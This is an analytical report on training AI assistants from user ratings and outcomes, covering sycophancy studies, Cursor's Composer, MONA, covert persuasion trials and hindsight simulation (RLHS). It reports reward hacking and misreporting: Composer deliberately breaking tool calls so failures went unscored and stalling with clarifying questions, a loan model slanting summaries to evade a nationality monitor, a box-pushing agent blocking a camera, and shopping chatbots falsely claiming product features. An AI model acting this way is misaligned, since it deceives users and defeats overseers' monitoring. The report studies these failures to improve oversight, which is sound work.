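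People object to some kinds of flattery when they see someone else receiving it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people across three studies read conversations between a chatbot and another user. The resulting scale has eight statements for judging a chatbot, grouped into uncritical agreement (such as whether it supported the user's viewpoint), obsequiousness (such as whether it "showed excessive flattery") and excitement.

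The scale distinguished chatbots instructed to flatter from those instructed to challenge. Readers who saw a chatbot as obsequious tended to view it unfavourably, but those who saw it as excited viewed it favourably, and the results for uncritical agreement were mixed. A company that trained a chatbot on onlookers' general approval might therefore reduce its obsequiousness before its uncritical agreement. It would do better to ask onlookers directly whether the chatbot had questioned the user's assumptions.

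### When a survey improves on engagement

Surveys have worked better as a correction to behavioural signals. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what 806 Twitter users saw with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent looking. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, then mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet.

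| Measure | Algorithm's tweets compared with the latest tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see more such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see more such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

In Twitter's own A/B tests, the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But when surveyed, users barely preferred its choices overall and liked its political choices less than the latest tweets, a problem that the data on time spent didn't show.

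Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. Its tweets were happier, less partisan and less angry than those in the engagement feed. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it included fewer tweets from the other political side. It also contained fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by what users said they wanted could therefore expose them less to opposing views.

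The researchers avoided much of this by changing how they broke ties. Users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets had equal scores, and the researchers had been ordering those at random. When they ranked the less hostile tweets first instead, the feed contained far fewer hostile tweets without showing users more from their own side. These feeds were all simulated from about 20 tweets per user, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, and nobody used the new rankings over time.

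The Twitter survey worked partly because people can recognise that they don't want more of something that holds their attention. Someone who spends ten minutes on a furious argument may still say she would prefer fewer of them. But someone whose chatbot has just told her she was right to cut off her sister sees no conflict between what holds her attention and what she wants. The people who wrote the tweets also weren't trying to please each survey respondent, whereas an assistant trained on satisfaction can adapt every answer to the person who will rate it. The political results are closer to the chatbot case, because many people do prefer to hear from their own side.

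### Whether better questions help

Flattery raises ratings much less on some questions than on others. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a flattering or a neutral version of GPT-4o. The neutral version neither affirmed nor attacked their views, which makes it a fairer comparison than the critical version in the experiments on personal conflicts. The last column of the table gives the approximate chance that a random person from the flattering group gives a higher rating than one from the neutral group, assuming normally distributed ratings.

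| What participants rated | Flattering version's lead, in standard deviations | Chance of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Validation and recognition of their strengths | 0.73 | 70% |
| Understanding and care | 0.54 | 65% |
| Confidence and clarity about next steps | 0.39 | 61% |
| Practical advice and new perspectives | 0.07 | 52% |

The last difference could easily be chance. A company that asked users about practical advice and new perspectives would reward flattery little or not at all, but wouldn't penalise it. Asking whether the assistant was "helpful" is too vague. In a three-week trial by the same researchers, people consistently rated conversations with the flattering version as more helpful than those with a neutral or challenging one.

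Anderson and colleagues suggest judging assistants on delayed outcomes such as clarity, regret and progress towards goals. Asking about clarity straight after the conversation would favour flattery, because being told you are right makes the next step seem clearer.

Asking people how much they learned looks more promising. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a validating, challenging or default chatbot. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot's results were close to the validating one's.

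Users can still feel they have learned something when they haven't. An assistant trained on that feeling could give them surprising false claims, or true facts that all support one side. A company could instead ask users to write down what they learned and have someone check it. The café investor might write that loyal friends make reliable business partners, and a reviewer could see the problem even if the investor gave the conversation the top rating.

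Asking the user what she would tell a friend in the same position might help her see the situation a little more as an outsider would. But if the assistant has convinced her that the investment is safe, she may recommend it to the friend too. Her answer would be more useful as text for someone to review than as a rating. The letters that Cheng and colleagues collected showed a difference in willingness to apologise that satisfaction scores would have hidden. The reviewer would still need some independent way to decide which advice was better.

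Comparing several assistants may also help users judge them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging versions of an assistant. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering version, often because they felt it understood them best. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. This may not contradict the political experiments, where people saw challenge as bias, because the praise for objectivity here came from people who already preferred to be challenged.

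A company can also ask users about their lives instead of the assistant. In the three-week trial, people given the flattering version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, even though they found their chatbot more helpful. Because the trial compared randomly assigned groups, it could show this difference without users having to notice the flattery or blame it. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 390 users per version, which is easy for a large company. But as with retention, the company can't trace the answer to particular responses, so the question is better suited to checking a new version before launch than to training.

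## Delayed follow-up in advice trials and in Cursor's coding agent

To find out how an answer worked out, a company can ask the user again later or observe what she did with the result, such as whether a programmer kept the code an assistant wrote. A later survey can reflect what the user has learned since, but it still depends on her opinion. Observing whether code stays in a project avoids asking for an opinion, but the code may stay only because nobody has checked it.

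### Asking people weeks after they took advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In the trial, 2,302 people talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group to discuss hobbies. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

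By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, since the chatbot also made suggestions about hobbies. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the control group, by 0.09, on a well-being measure that combined ten questionnaires. There was no detectable difference at the second survey.

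The second survey also asked whether the advice had made people feel better, a question that a company could easily turn into a reward. The two groups gave similar answers, so the question didn't distinguish advice about a marriage from advice about a hobby. In both groups, people who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. If acting on advice makes people feel better, an assistant could raise this rating by recommending things that are easy to do, such as a short walk, whether or not they address the problem. Readiness to change may also explain the link, by making people more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

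Some versions of the chatbot still produced different results in the delayed survey. When GPT-4o had access to participants' personal details, 77.7% of them followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. Well-being at the second survey was also slightly higher in the group whose details it had. A company could use a survey like this to compare two versions before launch.

The trial provides less evidence on whether a later survey would catch bad advice, because a filter removed potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them. Even without the filter, only 22 participants would have received one. The trial also can't show whether advice is better than no conversation at all, because the control group talked to a chatbot too.

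### Who answers and what they remember

The participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, so a company can't expect 95% of its own users to reply. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, and only 37.1% answered again after about a year. Of the 439 who did, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and a company that surveys only its current users would miss people like them.

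Drop-out biases survey results most when it depends on how the advice turned out. Suppose an assistant helps 700 users and harms 300. If half of the helped users and a fifth of the harmed users answer the survey, 85% of the replies are favourable, although the assistant helped only 70% of its users. If a new version puts off so many harmed users that only 5% of them reply, the favourable share rises to 96%, even though the assistant helps no more users than before.

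People also forget what they asked and what the assistant told them. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks users to rate a conversation on a subject such as travel or shopping just after it ends. If a user later opens an email on the same subject with wording very similar to the conversation's, the extension reminds her by showing the original exchange and asks her to rate it again.

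The paper mainly offers a method, but it includes results from a two-week trial with eight people. They had 182 conversations and re-rated 71 of them, on average 44 hours later.

| What participants rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

Every measure in the table moved against the assistant on balance, but only the change in trust was statistically significant, and barely (p = 0.045). The counts make the evidence look stronger than it is. Although 29 clarity ratings fell and none rose, the p-value was 0.068. The researchers' test would give that value if it compared people rather than individual ratings and only four people had changed their minds. If the first ratings were close to the top of the scale, they also had more room to fall than to rise. About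 69% of the conversations were about homework, which is very different from a decision like investing in a café.

The interviews are more informative than the counts. One participant, an estate agent, confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, and one of them told her it had been repealed. Another followed a recipe and found it was confusing and made too little food. The second participant also said the repeated surveys had made her notice how affirming the chatbot was, so asking for a second rating can change how people judge an assistant.

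The estate agent found out because a colleague happened to know better. Suppose an honest answer gets a favourable delayed rating 70% of the time. A falsely reassuring answer gets one 90% of the time if the user hasn't learned the truth by then, and 10% of the time if she has. If d is the chance that she learns the truth before the company asks for a rating, the reassuring answer gets a favourable rating with probability 0.9 − 0.8d, which exceeds 0.7 whenever d is below 0.25. Waiting therefore discourages false reassurance only if more than a quarter of users discover it before they are asked. Among the Claude users who came to believe in conspiracies against them, d may have been close to zero.

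An assistant can also influence d, for example by telling the user that results take a year to show or that she doesn't need to ask her accountant. When the company reminds her of the earlier advice, it is safer to show the original text than to have the assistant under review summarize it, because the assistant could describe its advice in whatever way earns a better rating.

### Learning from the user's next message

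Many users say how an answer worked out without anyone asking, for example by pasting in the error that a program produced. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train directly on such messages. Their method shows the model the user's next message and measures how it would change the probability of each word, or piece of a word, in the answer already given:

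A = log [P(word, given the conversation and the next message) / P(word, given the conversation)]

Training makes words with a positive A more likely and words with a negative A less likely. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. If the complaint cuts the probability of the extra words from 50% to 5% (invented figures), A is log 0.1, or about −2.3, so training makes those words less likely.

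Training on about 14,000 real conversations between ChatGPT models and their users raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares two answers. Its score for following exact instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got slightly worse at hard maths and coding prompts.

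Without a separate reward model, the policy has no predictor to exploit in the usual sense. But Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the method amounts to maximising what the user who replies wants. If that user is delighted to hear that her friend's café can't fail, the method teaches the model to say so more often. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives an example of a user responding positively after a model broke its safety rules, and reports mixed results from training on such feedback.

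Silence is also hard to interpret, since users may stop replying because they got what they needed or because they gave up. Kleine Buening and colleagues excluded about 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations available to them because those had no next message. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the same difficulty with copying text. Users often copy a good answer to a factual question, but they rarely copy anything from casual chat, even when they are satisfied. Signals like these depend partly on which conversations produce a reply or a copy at all, and a policy can learn to influence that.

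### How Cursor's agent avoided bad scores

The clearest example comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains the agent on the behaviour of real users. Cursor releases a version, collects users' responses to it, turns them into rewards and updates the model. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if nothing has become much worse. Because the cycle takes only about five hours, the data nearly always come from the version being trained, which reduces the risk of reinforcing a habit beyond the point where users like it.

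In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses were also 10.3% faster, which might explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages. Cursor doesn't give the number of users, the margins of error or how long an edit had to stay in the code to count. Users usually respond within an hour of an edit, so the delay is much shorter than in the advice trial.

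Composer found two ways to avoid bad scores without writing better code. One involved tool calls, the instructions Composer sends the editor to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to send one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task and never received a bad score for the failure.

Nothing had directly rewarded broken calls. Training probably made failed attempts less common without reducing broken calls, so broken calls gradually replaced attempts on hard tasks. An invented example shows the effect on the score. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 60 are easy and users keep the agent's edit 90% of the time, while 40 are hard and users keep it 30% of the time.

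| | Agent attempts every task | Agent breaks the call on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that count | 100 | 60 |
| Edits that users keep | 66 | 54 |
| Success rate on the tasks that count | 66% | 90% |

The success rate climbs by 24 points while users get 12 fewer useful edits. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

The other exploit was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour: Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and a question contains no code for a user to reject. If a kept edit earns 1 point, a rejected edit loses 1 and a question scores 0, the agent does better to ask whenever an edit has less than a 50% chance of success. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalise repeated questions, so the agent could keep putting off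 the edit. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward, though it doesn't say how.

Meta's thumbs predictor had the opposite fault and undervalued clarifying questions. The cause was similar in that both companies lacked a good way to score a turn where the assistant asks a useful question but doesn't yet deliver a result.

In both exploits, Composer changed which cases were scored, so it didn't need to persuade users that bad code was good. The same exploit can work on a survey whose unhappiest respondents drop out, or on a method that learns only from users who write back. The remedy is to count every task a user starts, including those that end in a broken tool call, a question or no reply from the user.

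Cursor's test results may need this check. If an agent declines the riskiest edits, a larger share of the edits it does make will stay in the code. Someone who gives up on the agent and writes the code herself sends no dissatisfied message. Cursor doesn't report the share of started tasks that ended in working code, which would show whether the 2.28% gain came from better edits or fewer attempts.

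### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues concede that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

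The last claim is true but doesn't support the argument, because both exploits arose where the reward failed to capture what users wanted. The rest is partly right, since real use did leave evidence outside the reward, such as the falling rate of edits, that a simulation might not have produced. But Cursor says it caught the clarifying questions through its own monitoring. Users' reactions had been feeding into the reward all along, and the agent had learned the habit anyway. Cursor doesn't say how it discovered the broken tool calls.

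A user's reaction works as a bug report only if the user notices the problem, the reaction reaches the logs, and someone looks at the right chart. A security flaw in working code is harder to notice than an agent that stops editing, and the edit containing the flaw counts as a success for as long as it stays in place. If someone finds the flaw a week later, Cursor may already have released more than 30 newer versions, each trained on data that treated such edits as good. User reactions also failed to expose the simulated booking assistant that learned to hide its errors, because users couldn't see what had happened and its cheating produced higher ratings and no complaints.

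### What a policy gains from a longer horizon

Cursor expects its agents to work unsupervised for hours, with users judging the finished result rather than each edit. It thinks this feedback will be rarer but clearer. But a longer wait also gives the agent more time to influence the user who will judge its work.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant can keep encouraging her to eat well, or soothe her worries about her health until she is happy to order fast food. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she rates encouragement 6 out of 10 every week. She rates soothing 4 for the first two weeks, because it isn't what she asked for, and 8 after that.

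| What training counts | Encouragement | Soothing |
|---|---|---|
| The first week's rating | 6 | 4 |
| All ratings over 4 weeks | 24 | 24 |
| All ratings over 10 weeks | 60 | 72 |
| Only the rating in week 10 | 6 | 8 |

Beyond four weeks, training favours talking Alice out of her own goal. Counting only the last rating makes this worse, because her early objections no longer lower the assistant's reward. Her final rating of 8 is sincere, since she is satisfied by then.

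Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple model in which one action changes the user permanently. If a policy can get a higher average reward from the changed user than from the original one, then over a long enough horizon the best policy always changes the user, because the gain recurs at every later step and eventually exceeds the one-time loss of reward from making the change.

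If an assistant judged everything by Alice's original wishes and her doctor later told her that an occasional burger is fine, the assistant would ignore this. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should count when those preferences change. Each rule either leaves room for unwanted influence or can make the assistant so cautious that it does little or nothing.

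The danger is smaller if the company credits only the answer it asks about, because the assistant then has only that one message in which to influence the user's later response, for example by warning her that early losses are normal. If the company also credits the hundred conversations in between, each one gives the assistant another chance to prepare her for the question.

### Approving each step in advance

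*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to remove the reward for such preparation. The method, developed at Google DeepMind, is called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's prediction, made at the time, of how useful the action will be later. In Alice's case, an overseer would judge in the first week whether soothing her was likely to serve her well, and the 8s she might give later wouldn't add to the assistant's reward for what it did that week.

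The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three artificial tasks, with the same feedback for both methods.

| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Correct but trivial tests, and programs that passed them and failed better ones | A lower score on its own tests, but better programs |
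| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that hinted at nationality through their tone | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocking the camera with one box so that both could go in | Pushing in one box |

In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, stopped mentioning it and instead described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It then rejected the English applicant on the basis of the negative summary. MONA gave the summary no credit for the later decision, so training did not encourage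 the model to slant it.

The hint reappeared in a variant where approval depended on results. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the researchers scored the summary by the outcome. The trained model learned to influence the frozen copy through the summary's tone. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a step looks sensible in advance, not on its results. They object to showing raters a simulated outcome for the same reason.

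This creates a dilemma for delayed follow-up, which is useful only because it reflects what happens after the advice. An overseer who judges the café advice in advance can't be swayed by a year of reassuring conversations, but she also doesn't know that the café will close. MONA protects against slow influence but gives up the user's knowledge of the outcome, so it works only as well as the overseer can predict that outcome.

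Farquhar and colleagues also say that MONA can't fix sycophancy, because a model can flatter a user in a single reply without a long plan. They don't recommend it for current systems, since avoiding bad strategies this way also means giving up good ones that an overseer wouldn't understand. The experiments are also far from ordinary use. Two of the tasks had only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

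A company could compromise by crediting each response only with the results of the next few steps. In the camera task, a medium horizon gave good results even when the overseer's predictions were poor, while a long one led to cheating again. The company could also keep late outcomes out of training and use them only to decide which version to release. That is still a form of selection, but it gives the policy far less detailed guidance on how to influence people.

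### How far weeks of conversation can move people

A long horizon is dangerous only if an assistant can change people over time. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters. Participants first spent four weeks getting to know the researchers' own chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of this group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

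| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The figure of 1 point could be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to this version never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics partway through to create more opportunities. When the subject did come up, the chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who heard the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

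Participants also rated the covertly persuasive version as more biased, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations each. They trusted it as much as the control group trusted theirs. They also used it about as often, but the researchers were paying them to have ten conversations a week. Training on retention or stated satisfaction might therefore discourage some covert persuasion. But when Velez and colleagues scored replies with a reward model, covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than openly persuasive replies to the same messages, so training on predicted preferences could teach an assistant to persuade more subtly.

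These results make slow manipulation of political opinion look less worrying, but they are weaker evidence about delayed ratings. The chatbot in the experiment followed a fixed, deliberately restrained instruction, while a policy trained on later ratings would try many approaches and keep those that worked. It would also have far more chances to influence the user, because someone who has invested in a café will keep raising the subject and the assistant only has to discuss it. This is closer to the open conversation, which shifted opinions ten times as much. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that took a favourable view of it. Their attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

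*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how persuasive an open conversation can be. Across 18,978 conversations, AI systems changed opinions more than champion debaters or professional fundraisers did. They also persuaded people to give more of a real £1 bonus to charity, raising the average donation by about 21p compared with a neutral conversation, while the fundraisers raised it by 7p. The AI systems' advantage in changing opinions seemed to come from how much they said. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they did no better than the best debaters.

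Participants were poor judges of those claims. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other party had made things up, and false claims were as closely linked as true ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Asking users how much they learned would therefore do little to discourage confident errors, although it had looked promising as a survey question.

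Most of the effect faded over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the shift in opinion had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Kirk and colleagues saw a similar decline with warm chatbots, which improved people's mood at first but less and less over the month. This is good evidence for asking for ratings later, because most of what a persuasive answer adds to an immediate rating will have worn off by then.

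Persuasion fades when the persuader goes away, but an assistant that someone uses every day can renew the effect. Velez and colleagues tested brief remarks repeated over weeks, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested long conversations without later reinforcement. Neither tested long conversations repeated over weeks about a decision that the user keeps bringing up. Training on late ratings would reward an assistant for using those conversations to raise the ratings, so a company has reason to apply each rating only to the answer it asked the user about.

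## Showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge

If a company waits a year to ask about the café, few users will answer, and the assistant will have had a year to influence their answers. The company could instead show a rater the conversation and a simulated account of the following year, then collect a *hindsight rating* the same afternoon. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method based on this idea, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation.

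### Whose forecast the rating depends on

Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice has just influenced her guess. Let s be a possible state of the world, such as whether a television has a certain feature, and let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the utility she can expect if the world is in state s and she acts on z. Then

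Foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

Expected hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) × EU(s, z)

where each sum runs over the possible states. The user's own probability for s, after talking to the assistant, is b(s | z). The simulator's probability for s, based on its separate information w, is P(s | w). In practice the simulator produces one outcome at a time and the rater reacts to it. The hindsight value of a single outcome adds up the benefit at each step, with later steps counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on up to step N, where γ is slightly below 1.

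The user's state of mind appears in both formulas because she acts on what the assistant told her. But the assistant can't change P if the company keeps the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. Liang and colleagues therefore claim that the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. They say this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on the assistant's words.

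### A television that may not be 8K

Most of the experiments took place in a simulated shop. A customer needs a product with one particular feature, and only the chatbot can see the product details. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product without the feature scores −1. Buying a product with the feature scores the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when one was available for $400 scores 0.8.

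In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest 8K television. Televisions A and C were both 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. B cost $1,010, but its listing didn't give the resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B was 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot also claimed that B could play 3D films, which the product data contradicted. A chatbot trained with hindsight named A and C as the 8K models and recommended C.

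Suppose B has a 30% chance (an invented figure) of being 8K. If the chatbot says B is 8K, the customer believes it completely and buys B. If the chatbot is honest, she thinks B has a 30% chance of being 8K and buys C.

| Who forecasts whether B is 8K | Value of the false claim | Value of the honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| The customer, after the conversation | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| A simulator that gives B a 30% chance | −0.40 | 0.91 |
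| A simulator that gives B a 50% chance | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| A simulator that gives B a 90% chance | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The honest answer scores below 1 because B might have been a cheaper suitable choice. In the first row, the false claim scores higher because it raises the customer's 30% to 100%. It can't change the simulator's estimate this way, and even a simulator that is wrong by 20 points ranks the honest answer higher.

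In the last row, though, the false claim scores higher again. The assistant has steered the customer towards a product that the simulator already overrates, which is a form of *exploiting the predictor*. In this example, the false claim scores higher once the simulator gives B more than an 87% chance. Liang and colleagues are right that the assistant has no reason to manipulate the simulator, but it can still benefit from the simulator's existing errors.

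The paper's formal proof addresses how far into the future the rater can see. It bounds the effect of everything after step N by γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ), multiplied by the range of possible benefits at each step. If γ is 0.9 and each step is worth between 0 and 1, later steps could change a comparison by up to 3.1 points when the rater sees up to step 10, but by only 0.05 when the rater sees up to step 50. The bound doesn't cover mistakes in the simulation.

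### Training in the simulated shop

Llama-3.1-70B played the customers. Each visited two shops, talked to a chatbot in each, decided what to buy, and chose the shop with the more satisfactory service. In ordinary training, customers chose between the shops before learning whether their purchases met the requirement, and in hindsight training they chose afterwards. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each of two small assistants, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and tested the trained assistants on 1,200 scenarios.

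They trained the assistants with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a reward model. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a normalised scale.

| Algorithm | When customers judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
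|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Since no purchase can score below −1, an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed. Their satisfaction was still nearly perfect. Hindsight training removed most of the gap between satisfaction and utility, but the resulting utility of 0.18 is only a little higher than customers would have had if they bought nothing.

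*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at what the ordinarily trained assistants had learned. It comes from an overlapping team and reuses the same trained models, so it isn't an independent replication. For the cheapest product in each scenario, the researchers varied the information the assistant had about the feature the customer wanted.

| What Llama-3-8B knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | Claimed the product had it, after training |
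|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the feature is present half the time, and the assistant has the correct information about it, its "yes" is right 88% of the time before training and 59% afterwards. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate the model's beliefs. They concluded that training had mostly preserved its ability to identify the facts but made it less likely to report them.

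### What 200 people thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained with immediate feedback and one with hindsight, on 200 people. Each participant saw a list of products and a requirement, and could ask the chatbot about the feature or the price before deciding. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

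| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test on immediate satisfaction would have been useless here. It would need about 6,200 people per version to detect a real difference of 0.05 points, and the version that misled them would then score higher.

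Immediate ratings correlated with true utility when people used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but there was no significant correlation when they used the ordinarily trained one. A customer can judge a purchase reasonably well if the chatbot has told her the truth about it. So the quality of an immediate rating depends partly on the assistant being rated. A company that checks its ratings against outcomes once, with an honest assistant, can't assume the result will hold after more training.

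The study is good evidence that people react to the outcome much as the simulated customers did, but weaker evidence about live conversations, because the chatbots' replies were scripted. Liang and colleagues used ten scenarios, with ten people per version in each, so the results for each version depend on the replies to ten shopping problems. Their statistical tests appear to treat the 100 people per version as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Participants also had no money at stake, and they couldn't ask the chatbot how it knew that a television was 8K.

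### Whether the honesty carried over

Training an assistant to sell televisions honestly might make it more honest about other things. Liang and colleagues checked this on several public tests without further training. On TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw false answers, they found that the harm from ordinary training and the benefit from hindsight training both carried over. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on two other tests, HaluEval and TrustLLM.

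| Test | Original model | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval: spotting invented content in answers | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval: spotting invented content in summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM: average over four hallucination tasks | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM: refusing to reveal private information | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| TrustLLM: changing an answer to suit the user (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |

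Ordinary training reduced the model to roughly chance accuracy on HaluEval's yes-or-no questions. Hindsight training avoided that damage but hardly improved on the original model. The gains were larger on TrustLLM's hallucination and privacy tasks. Sycophancy barely changed, which makes sense because a customer asking about a dishwasher gives the chatbot few opinions to agree with. These results don't show that hindsight training on shopping conversations would make an assistant less flattering when a user describes a quarrel with her sister.

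### What buyers and non-buyers never find out

In the human study, people who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. A chatbot could therefore avoid bad hindsight ratings by talking people out of buying. The simulated booking assistant did much the same once a judge filtered out its false claims.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a buyer gives a rating of 5 if the product suits her and 1 if it doesn't, while a customer who buys nothing gives 4 because the chatbot seemed careful. If the product has a probability p of being suitable, recommending it earns an average rating of 1 + 4p, which is below 4 whenever p is less than 75%. But if a suitable purchase helps her as much as an unsuitable one hurts her, buying helps her on average whenever p is above 50%. When p is between 50% and 75%, training would therefore reward the chatbot for discouraging purchases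 that would have been worth the risk.

Buyers can also miss a chatbot's mistake after the purchase. Liang and colleagues present a failure in which a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A $950 model and a $770 model both have them, but the hindsight-trained chatbot says that only the $950 model does, and the customer buys it. She is satisfied because her dishwasher meets the requirement and she never learns about the cheaper one, although her purchase scores only 0.81.

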